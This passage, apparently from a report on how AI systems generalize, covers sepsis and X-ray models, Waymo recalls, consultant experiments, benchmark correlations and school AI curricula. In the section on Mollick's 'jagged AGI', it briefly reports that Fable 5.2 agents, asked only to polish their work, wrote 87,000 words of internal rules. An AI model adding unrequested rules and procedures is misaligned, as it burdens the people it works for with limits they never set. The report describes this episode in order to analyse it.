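Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by choosing training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from those hospitals. When it was roughly ten times as common at one as at the other, the network's score rose on new X-rays from those hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana. This is stronger evidence about the cause than most field studies can provide. The size of the effect in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

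### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which supplies patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that alerts staff to patients at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases in that study, and only 12% of its warnings were correct.

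The gap between the two figures does not measure the effect of moving to a new hospital, because Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, while the researchers used a clinical definition. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Results also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of this version, so at worst it did no better than guessing.

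Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the warning threshold separately at each site so that the model caught 60% of the cases it could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
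|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable early score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests. At every site, the new version did better than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But every site had first fine-tuned the new model on its own past patients, so the study doesn't show how the model would do at a hospital that skipped this step.

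Even after fine-tuning, the same score meant different things at different sites. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its scorable cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis before the hour was up without having had a blood count. At Michigan, this left 70% of cases. The model caught 60% of those, so it warned of only about 42% of all cases.

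When a model is in use, its warnings can also affect the outcome used to judge them, which would not happen in a laboratory test. The clinical definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only after staff order cultures and antibiotics, and a warning may prompt those orders. The overall rate of sepsis did not change after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was not large.

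### Other medical tests since 2025

Skin-cancer systems still lose accuracy under realistic conditions. In June, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported a study in which additional clinical data did not improve an AI system's accuracy. The researchers thought the likely reason was a distribution shift, because the system was trained on close-ups and tested on more distant, complex photos. The system also seemed to miss melanomas on the hands and feet especially often, perhaps because public training collections contain few of them.

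*The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a meta-analysis covering work up to 2025, reports that when researchers set a system to catch 95% of melanomas, it correctly cleared at most 4.3% of harmless lesions on the hands and feet of Black patients. It would have sent nearly all the patients with these harmless lesions for unnecessary checks.

The meta-analysis also found that melanomas made up 30% to 50% of most test sets, compared with 2% to 5% of the lesions that dermatologists assess in practice. This is a label shift, as with the spam filter. When melanomas are rarer, a smaller share of the same classifier's warnings are correct.

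*Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, covers an early hospital pilot of COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis tool that uses a language model. The tool caught 68% to 72% of cases, and about a third of its warnings were correct. The review calls the pilot limited in scale and the language model's robustness unproven. A pilot like this can show that a tool is promising, but not whether it would work equally well at another hospital, where doctors may write their notes differently.

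### Driverless cars in unusual situations

On April 20, 2026, an empty driverless taxi run by Alphabet's Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going.

The car had recognized the danger but responded to it wrongly. That day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions made the failure less likely but did not improve the cars' ability to handle a flood.

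NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving and took measures to improve how its cars respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again, and by June 29 it had updated the software on every vehicle capable of driverless operation.

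AI systems can also fail in common situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo updated the software on November 17 and said it believed its cars now handled this situation better than human drivers. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

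### What recall reports can show

These reports are good evidence that a failure happened and that a whole fleet may share it. Waymo estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the flood defect, because the fault was in the driving system they shared. One person's mistake on a flooded road is much weaker evidence about other drivers. But a company can also correct thousands of cars at once.

The reports do not show how often the cars fail. The report gives 13 dated construction-zone events but not the number of encounters, so the cars could have failed in half of 26 encounters or 0.1% of 13,000. Outsiders also do not know whether floods and closed ramps were rare in the training data. A company that looks hard for problems and reports them promptly may also seem less safe than one that does neither.

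Crash rates per mile are more useful than a list of recalls for judging overall safety because they account for how far the cars have driven. Waymo has published comparisons in which its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Like any average, however, a crash rate can hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. Suppose a fleet has two injury crashes per million miles and encounters a flooded high-speed road once every ten million miles. Even if every such encounter ended in an injury crash, the rate would rise only from 2 to 2.1 per million miles.

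Restrictions on where the cars drive also affect the comparison. When Waymo keeps its cars off freeways or flood-prone roads, its crash rate excludes those miles, though people may still be driving them. A fair comparison needs human crash rates for the same kinds of road and weather. A driverless car could well be safer than a person on most trips but still be a bad choice in a flash flood.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

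*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that avoids some of these problems by randomly assigning 758 people at Boston Consulting Group to groups. The first version of the paper, released in 2023, introduced the term "jagged frontier". Tasks are inside the frontier if AI helps people do them and outside it if AI makes people's work worse, even though both kinds may look equally hard.

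Some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and some used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to write good prompts. About half the participants developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster, and their work was rated more than 30% higher in quality.

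The others had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, although the spreadsheet alone seemed to be enough.

| | Correct answer | Average time | Rating for coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
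| GPT-4 and prompting advice | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The prompting advice seems to have made matters worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. More worryingly, graders who had not been told the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even among people who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager reading the recommendations would have had little reason to suspect the wrong ones.

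The experiment shows that AI can lower the quality of skilled work, but not how often this happens. The researchers used only one task outside the frontier and chose it because GPT-4 failed at it. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, says in One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs* that such a task was hard to find. Because the experiment tested consultants using GPT-4, the result also depends on both the model's mistakes and the consultants' willingness to accept them.

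Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model can bring any task inside the frontier. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so the brand case may no longer be difficult for them. To learn whether people have become better at noticing AI's errors, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a current model and a task that it still gets wrong. Rerunning the brand case would only test whether AI has improved.

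### A hurricane model in a new season

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has stayed accurate on storms that formed after the company trained it. DeepMind trained the model on decades of global weather data and specialized data on extreme cyclones, according to Insurance Institute's *The hurricane AI saw coming* (2026). In 2025, by the US National Hurricane Center's own account, the model slightly outperformed the center's official forecasts of storm tracks 12 to 72 hours ahead. It also matched the center's skill at forecasting the intensity of three storms in the strongest category, so its success extended beyond ordinary storms.

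In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports results for the 2026 season up to September 6 in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track forecasts had smaller errors than those of any other publicly available model in the comparison, and beat the official forecasts by as much as 30% five days ahead. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones.

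This is unusually good field evidence. The forecasts came before the outcomes, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data, and the averages include successes as well as failures. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled the figures, so they do not depend on the developer's account.

But part of the gap exists because human forecasters choose to change their forecasts gradually. They accept some loss of accuracy because a predicted track that jumps every six hours makes it harder to decide whether to evacuate. The model with the smallest average error is therefore not always the best one to act on. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its early forecasts swung back and forth, and Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

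A similar system, the European weather centre's AI model, forecast storm tracks well in 2025 but did much worse on intensity. Its intensity forecasts were less accurate than averages from past storms, and it badly underestimated how strong storms would become. In August 2026, the centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. The correction did not yet cover the sets of forecasts that professionals rely on most.

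### Why some systems did better

The storms in a new hurricane season follow the same physics as earlier ones, and DeepMind's training data covered the whole world. The jointly trained pneumonia network, by contrast, had learned a link between hospital and disease that was useless anywhere else. This difference probably matters a lot, but it can't fully explain the results, because the European AI model faced the same 2025 storms as DeepMind's and still failed at forecasting intensity.

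Local checks also differed. The Hurricane Center spent 2025 experimenting with AI models and verifying them, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that hospitals commonly install sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. All four health systems in their study, however, adapted the model first, which may be one reason the results were better than in 2021.

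Finally, some errors are much easier to notice than others. A forecaster learns within five days where a storm went, and people easily notice a car in a flood. But a hospital may never learn that an earlier warning would have helped a patient, and AI made the consultants' wrong answers more persuasive. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first version of Epic's sepsis model, four years after the study that criticized it. These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters, but quick feedback clearly makes a weakness easier to find and fix.

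Results from even a good local test can go out of date. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from a period ending in February 2021, but 0.67 on another set of patients from the same institution, from a period ending in January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time may not be the only cause. A hospital that tested the model at the start would have missed the lower accuracy unless it kept comparing the model's outputs with later test results.

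## Comparisons between tasks and with people

Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that skill at one kind of task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. She gives examples such as the kiwi problem and quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

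Mitchell's claim is about how well a result on one task predicts the result on another, while Sutskever's is about how much practice a skill takes and how far the skill then extends. Sutskever's example is two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other does very well after 100 hours. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career and thinks today's models are more like the first. Both students would do well in a programming contest, so high scores alone can't show which one a model resembles.

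### Scores that rise together

Benchmark scores offer one way to test Mitchell's claim. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared how 15 benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model that is good at mathematics is therefore usually good at coding too.

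Even with these correlations, a model's second score can be hard to predict from its first. If scores roughly follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.68, knowing the first score reduces the typical error in guessing the second by only about 27%.

Researchers use *factor analysis* to summarize many such correlations. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that the method separates variation shared across tests from variation specific to each test. If one hidden quantity can reproduce most of the differences between models, a single number per model is nearly as informative as the whole table of scores. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most total variation.

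In the simplest case, every pair of tests has the same correlation r. With K tests, the first component's share of the variance is then

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

Five tests with correlations of 0.875 give a share of (1 + 4 × 0.875) ÷ 5 = 90%, while five unrelated tests give 20%. The share also depends on the number of tests. With correlations of 0.4, it is 52% for five tests and 46% for ten, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

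Krakauer (2026) reports the highest recent figure in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure from a broader set of tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews older work, including a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac.

| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
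|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onward | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Typical figures that Krakauer gives for people | People | Various | 40–60% |

Mitchell's contrast looks wrong as a claim about correlations, because benchmark scores correlate across models at least as strongly as mental test scores do across people.

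### Why the correlations are so high

The comparison is less fair than it looks because the models come from different years. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, because companies design each model to improve on the last. Similarly, in a group of children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. One benchmark in Epoch AI's comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

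Krakauer also analysed shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. Krakauer interprets this as models becoming more specialized once companies began training them to reason at length, but four models are too few to establish this. Leading models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of these tests by then, so random differences would have made up more of the remaining variation.

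Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The worlds would differ on a task that no company had worked on, because only in the deep world would there be reason to expect a good result.

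A second, weaker component in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent explanation, though it was only borderline significant. It separates models that are relatively good at agent tasks from those that are relatively good at vision and mathematics. The five models at the agent end were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

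### Gaps within one model

Strong correlations across models are compatible with very large gaps within each model. Here is an invented example:

| | Contest mathematics | Counting objects in a photo |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 10% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% |
| Model C | 90% | 50% |

The correlation is 1, and one factor explains all the variance. Yet model C solves 90% of contest problems and miscounts objects half the time, which would be astonishing in a person. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because it depends only on how each model compares with the other models on each test.

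Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found both patterns. They found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models, mostly from 2025, tests that psychologists use with people. In one, the test-taker looks for tokens hidden in boxes and loses credit for opening boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes as images. Adding text raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although it contained no new information.

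In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models for as many distinct, coherent ideas as possible on each question. Scores on general and scientific questions correlated at 0.76 across models, but individual models were uneven across fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did well on condensed matter physics and worse on nanoscience. The comparison included no scientists, and a physicist would probably also have fewer ideas about neuroscience than about physics, so this is weaker evidence that models differ from people.

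### Transfer in people

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills such as algebra and geometry, from far transfer, between loosely related ones such as algebra and Chinese. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, describe an analysis of 14 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results). It covered 21,968 participants and several kinds of training, including memory exercises, video games, music and chess.

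Near transfer was real. Far transfer at first appeared to be 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It fell to zero when the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and counted only studies with an active control group. People in such a group do another engaging activity, so they also have a reason to expect improvement.

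Near transfer is not guaranteed either. *Training Willpower* reviews 16 meta-analyses. Ten found significant near transfer, and four found significant far transfer. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* pooled six trials with 376 people who had mild cognitive impairment. The estimate for near transfer was 0.14 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.23 to 0.50.

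Human abilities correlate strongly even though training one rarely improves very different ones. People who are good at algebra tend to have large vocabularies, but practising algebra doesn't teach them words. For the same reason, a general factor in AI benchmark scores is not evidence that training a model on one task helps with another.

People are not good at far transfer from a training course, which also limits what Sutskever's claim can mean. The AI agents that Xi and colleagues trained were broadly similar, improving far more in the environment they practised in than elsewhere. If people have an advantage, it is more likely to be in near transfer, robustness and the amount of practice they need. Sutskever's example is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. He accepts that evolution may have prepared people for vision and movement, but thinks mathematics and coding are too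 recent for this to be likely.

One objection is that a learner driver has also had some sixteen years of experience with moving objects. The training studies do not address this, because their courses are too short to test how years of school and everyday life affect general ability. Sutskever's remark is also a year old, and GPT-6 Astra has since learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median successful player. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says it is unclear how to talk about transfer in a language model "trained on everything", especially in mathematics.

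### Matched instructions, practice and tools

A comparison between people and AI is fair only if both do the same task under similar conditions. In the test with hidden tokens, comparing people who relied on memory with models that had a full record would have underrated the people. The format of a task also affects scores. On a written version of a well-known pattern puzzle, nine people averaged 43%, whereas an earlier study had found an average of 81% on the picture version. The models did better with text. A comparison that used only one format could therefore put either side ahead, depending on the format.

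Instructions can favour one side, for instance if only the people see a solved example. If a model can run programs, the people compared with it should have at least a calculator. Practice is the hardest condition to match. Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that exams for people rest on the assumption that candidates have not memorized much of the internet, whereas a model may have read thousands of similar questions.

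Control experiments can expose some of these problems. Mitchell tells Quanta Magazine about an AI system that seemed good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers removed the diagrams, it could still answer the questions, because their wording was a clue to the answers.

### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, who worked on the consultant experiment, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard. He thinks important gaps remain, but that they are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

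Mollick asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game with bells to ring. The model also interpreted the poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but identified none of them on its own. Mollick is unsure whether the problems came from the model, a difference in taste or the vague request.

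Another example concerns knowing when to stop. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), Mollick had Fable 5.2 lead a group of agents that built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days. He then told them to stop building and polish what they had. The agents set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

These trials are good evidence that Fable 5.2 can do expert work in several fields, but they are one person's experience, and no human expert received the same requests. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to repeat it.

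The claim about simple errors is probably too strong. *Fable Falls On Its Face* describes an earlier version of Fable that still could not count fingers. Fable 5.2 itself got about one in fifteen questions wrong in Kelly and colleagues' test of short, easy questions, though its error rate in everyday use is probably lower. Simple errors still occur, though they may have become rare enough for one careful user to miss them.

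### How a measured drop can mislead

Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 40% of a benchmark's questions and can solve 70% of the rest. It scores 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = 82%. On reworded questions that it has not memorized, it scores 70%. The score drops by 12 points because contamination had inflated the original result, but the drop could be mistaken for brittleness. Researchers can check for this by writing entirely new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model also scores about 70% on those, the rewording probably didn't make the questions harder for it.

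Ceilings have the opposite effect and can hide large differences. Two models may both score 99% on easy questions, then 90% and 60% on harder ones from the same field. Similarly, if people score 99% both before and after a change, the change may still have made the task harder for them in a way that only more difficult questions would reveal.

Small samples make scores less precise. A score of 80 out of 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of about 11. The nine people who averaged 43% on the written pattern puzzle varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 56%. GPT-5's score of 54% falls within that range, so it is weak evidence that the model was better than people.

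Noise can also look like a meaningful pattern. Gobet and Sala retell an example in which a computer generated 30 studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, all from a single true correlation of 0.33. With an average of only 40 people per study, chance alone made the correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56. The link also seemed to be found more reliably in large organisations, even though the computer had assigned the organisations' sizes at random. Comparisons of AI models carry a similar risk. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Cartography* that leaderboard scores contain a lot of noise, which makes it unclear when rankings reflect real differences in ability.

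### Points and error ratios

Even a precisely measured drop can look large or small depending on the scale.

| Fall in accuracy | Points lost | Error rate before and after | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 95% | 4 | 1% to 5% | 5 |
| 60% to 50% | 10 | 40% to 50% | 1.25 |

If the first row describes people and the second a model, the model is more brittle when measured in points, and the people are more brittle when measured by error ratio. Both scales are valid, but they serve different purposes. Points give the number of extra failures per hundred tasks, while the ratio matters more to an office staffed to correct one error per hundred tasks that suddenly has five. Error ratios are unstable when errors are rare, though. On a test of 100 questions, the first row would be a change from one mistake to five, which could easily be chance.

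Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% may not be the same improvement as a rise from 85% to 95%. The simplest remedy is to choose questions on which people and models start at about the same accuracy, so that percentage-point drops and error ratios give the same answer about which side lost more. Where this isn't possible, researchers should report both measures.

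### A test that could separate the two views

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a *jaggedness index* in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. The index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, which gives an index of 0.91. The newer model was therefore more even across these two tasks.

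This two-task example only illustrates the method, and it used experts as the baseline for mathematics but not for the puzzles. The index also measures how uneven a model's performance is compared with people's, not how predictable it is. An uneven model could have the same strengths and weaknesses every year, and people who knew them could plan around them.

A test of Mitchell's claim would start with pairs of tasks that people judge similar before anyone knows how the models will do, because choosing tasks that models fail would guarantee gaps. A large group of people and all the leading models from the past few months would then answer new, unpublished questions under matched conditions. Each model would need several runs to separate lasting weaknesses from random errors.

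Researchers would derive one rule for predicting the second score from the first using the people's results, and another using earlier models' results. If the human rule predicted new models' scores about as well as other people's, Mitchell's contrast would be wrong for those tasks. If only the rule from earlier models predicted those scores well, AI skills would be regular but unlike human ones. If both rules made much larger errors for models than the human rule made for people, that would be strong evidence for Mitchell's contrast.

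Epoch AI suggests a related test of whether the general factor is deep. It involves finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders because they can't see a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it.

Testing Sutskever's claim would require a learning experiment. Researchers would teach people and models the same new skill, count the examples each needs to reach a set level of performance, and then test both on variations of the skill without further practice. As with ARC-AGI-3, the researchers could not match what the people and models had learned beforehand.

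## How introductory courses present these limits

School frameworks and introductory university courses tend to teach that an AI system depends on its training data. They differ in how old their claims about AI are and in whether students learn how to test a system themselves.

### School guidelines from 2020

AI4K12, a US initiative of computer scientists and computing teachers, has been developing national guidelines for schools since 2018. Its machine learning chart, *Draft Big Idea 3* (2020), sets goals for four age groups. The current file's name includes a version date of August 2026, but the text dates from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. All five charts in the series are still drafts open for comment, according to AI4K12's *Gradeband Progression Charts*.

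One of the best examples, meant for the youngest children, has a computer learn from four healthy foods (broccoli, green beans, peas and spinach) and three unhealthy ones (donuts, cake and candy bars). The computer might classify green gummy bears as healthy, because colour separates the seven foods perfectly. But so does being a vegetable, so the data can't determine which rule the computer learns. The experiment with stars and moons had the same problem.

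Students in grades 6–8 learn that a model can go wrong if new inputs "don't resemble the training data" or if the data contain irrelevant correlations. For example, a model might refuse loans to everyone in a town called Pleasantville because most of the rejected applicants in its training data lived there. The lesson covers both distribution shift and shortcuts, but the chart lists them under "bias", next to examples about race. A student could easily conclude that the problem is always unfair treatment of some group, which isn't true of a robot arm that fails because someone moved its camera.

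AI4K12 does want students to check their models. Children in grades 3–5 train a classifier and try it on new inputs, and high-school students measure accuracy on a separate test set. They learn that this gives an "unbiased prediction of the reasoner's performance on new inputs". That is true only if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the test set, unlike Bhatia's easy puzzle boards. AI4K12 also advises students to consider additional training when results are poor, but more examples of the same kind may not remove a shortcut the model has learned.

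The chart's claims about what computers can do are more outdated. Students in grades 6–8 learn that computers "only solve narrowly defined problems". This was a fair description of most systems in 2020, but it is wrong about today's general-purpose models. Younger students learn that people, unlike computers, adapt to unfamiliar situations and make connections to prior learning. This conflates adaptation with transfer. GPT-6 Astra has since adapted very well to unfamiliar games, and people show little transfer from a training course to very different skills.

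AI4K12 has updated other material. Its older poster, *5 Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence*, described AI as lacking the general reasoning and conversational abilities "of even a child". The revised *Five Big Ideas Poster* still presents natural conversation as an ideal, but one that large language models are helping to make possible. Other organizations use the old chart. CSTA's *Artificial Intelligence Design Brief for Standards Writers* (2026), from the US association of computing teachers, links to AI4K12's charts, so wording from 2020 could end up in new school standards.

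### The European Commission and OECD framework

The European Commission and the OECD presented the AILit Framework, their AI literacy guidelines for primary and secondary schools, on June 18, 2026, according to the Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. The framework's 19 competences include deciding whether to accept an AI system's output. More than 2,000 people helped shape the final version, which will contribute to part of the 2029 PISA tests, the OECD's international comparison of students.

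Its main statement about limits is that AI simulates emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality but lacks them. The four sources cited for this are from 2016 to 2023, while the statement on energy use cites sources from 2024 and 2025.

Newer sources would not entirely solve the problem, because the statement is hard to test. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was new to mathematicians, but someone could still call it simulated originality. Whether that description is right is a philosophical question, and answering it would not much help a student who needs to know how often a model answers a certain kind of question correctly.

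The statement also treats all AI alike, even though another part of the framework explains that there are many types. In one activity, students classify problems as data-based, emotional or creative, then discuss whether AI could help. Such broad categories are a weak guide to what AI can do, because its capability is jagged. In the consulting experiment, GPT-4 improved people's work on a new shoe and made their advice about brands worse, though both were ordinary business tasks.

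The framework gives better guidance on checking individual answers. For example, students compare an AI system's restaurant recommendations with other sources, or its solution to a mathematics problem with the method their teacher taught. These checks can catch a wrong answer, but they don't reveal brittleness, because a correct answer might have been wrong if the student had phrased the question slightly differently.

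Two of the activities come close to testing this. In one, students compare the answers to two versions of a prompt and work out which features made one version better. According to the related background statement, an AI system may give different outputs for the same input. But students don't run the same prompt twice, so they can't tell whether the wording or chance made the difference.

In the other, advanced students are supposed to compare a system's performance across different inputs and users. The accompanying exercise has them fill in model cards, short descriptions of a system's purpose and limitations, for tools that classmates have only proposed, so they have no working system to test. AI4K12's *Draft Big Idea 5* (2022) also uses model cards, but students there can make a classifier first, so they could put its measured accuracy on the card.

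A simpler activity in the AILit Framework does demonstrate failure on unfamiliar inputs. One student plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed criteria, and the class watches what happens when new pictures don't fit those criteria. The "robot" follows hand-written rules, so a teacher would still have to explain that a trained model can fail in a less noticeable way, by giving a confident but wrong answer.

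UNESCO's *AI Competency Framework for Students*, by Miao and Shiohira, has a similar scope. It sets out 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and applications, and system design. None of these areas is specifically about reliability, though testing would fit under system design.

### Distribution shift at university

University material is more precise. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the free online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, states that it is impossible to learn a robust classifier without some assumption about how the training data relate to the new data.

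Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs with 5% error, and then every label is swapped while the photos stay the same. Its error rises to 95%, and nothing in the training data could have prevented this. The limit is mathematical, so it applies to newer models too.

An early edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* tells two stories that are harder to check. In one, a roadside detector was "a disaster" in a real car because every roadside in its computer-generated training images had the same texture. In the other, a US Army classifier seemed to recognize tanks in a forest but had learned to recognize shadows, because the photos with and without tanks were taken at different times of day. The book gives no date or source for the tank story. Gwern Branwen traced its many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. The ruler in the skin-cancer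 photos is an example of the same kind of shortcut that comes from a published paper.

Another example in Dive into Deep Learning is a medical test that could separate sick people from healthy ones almost perfectly, but only because the two groups also differed in age, diet and other respects. The book calls this covariate shift. A reader on its discussion forum asked whether it should be called label shift instead.

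Neither term fits perfectly. Suppose the sick people in the training data were older than the healthy ones. Healthy patients in a clinic would then look different from the healthy people in the training data, which rules out pure label shift. It is covariate shift only if the test results fully determine the diagnosis. If they leave some doubt, a result typical of older people would nearly always mean "sick" in the training data but often mean "healthy" in the clinic. The right prediction for the same input would differ, so this is partly concept shift. Students who learn the three types from tidy examples may not realize that real cases can mix them.

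### Lessons in how to check

Some courses teach students how to detect a shift. *Dataset shift*, a lecture from an MIT course on machine learning in healthcare, describes training a classifier to tell old records from new ones, the same test that estimates the distance in the domain-adaptation bound. The lecture applies this to wound-healing data, comparing records from 2013 with earlier ones, then the first two thirds of 2013 with the last third. It also recommends plotting how common each answer is over time, which can reveal label shift.

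In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka recommends the same method for covariate shift and calls it adversarial validation. His example is a spam filter whose users receive much longer emails than those in its training data.

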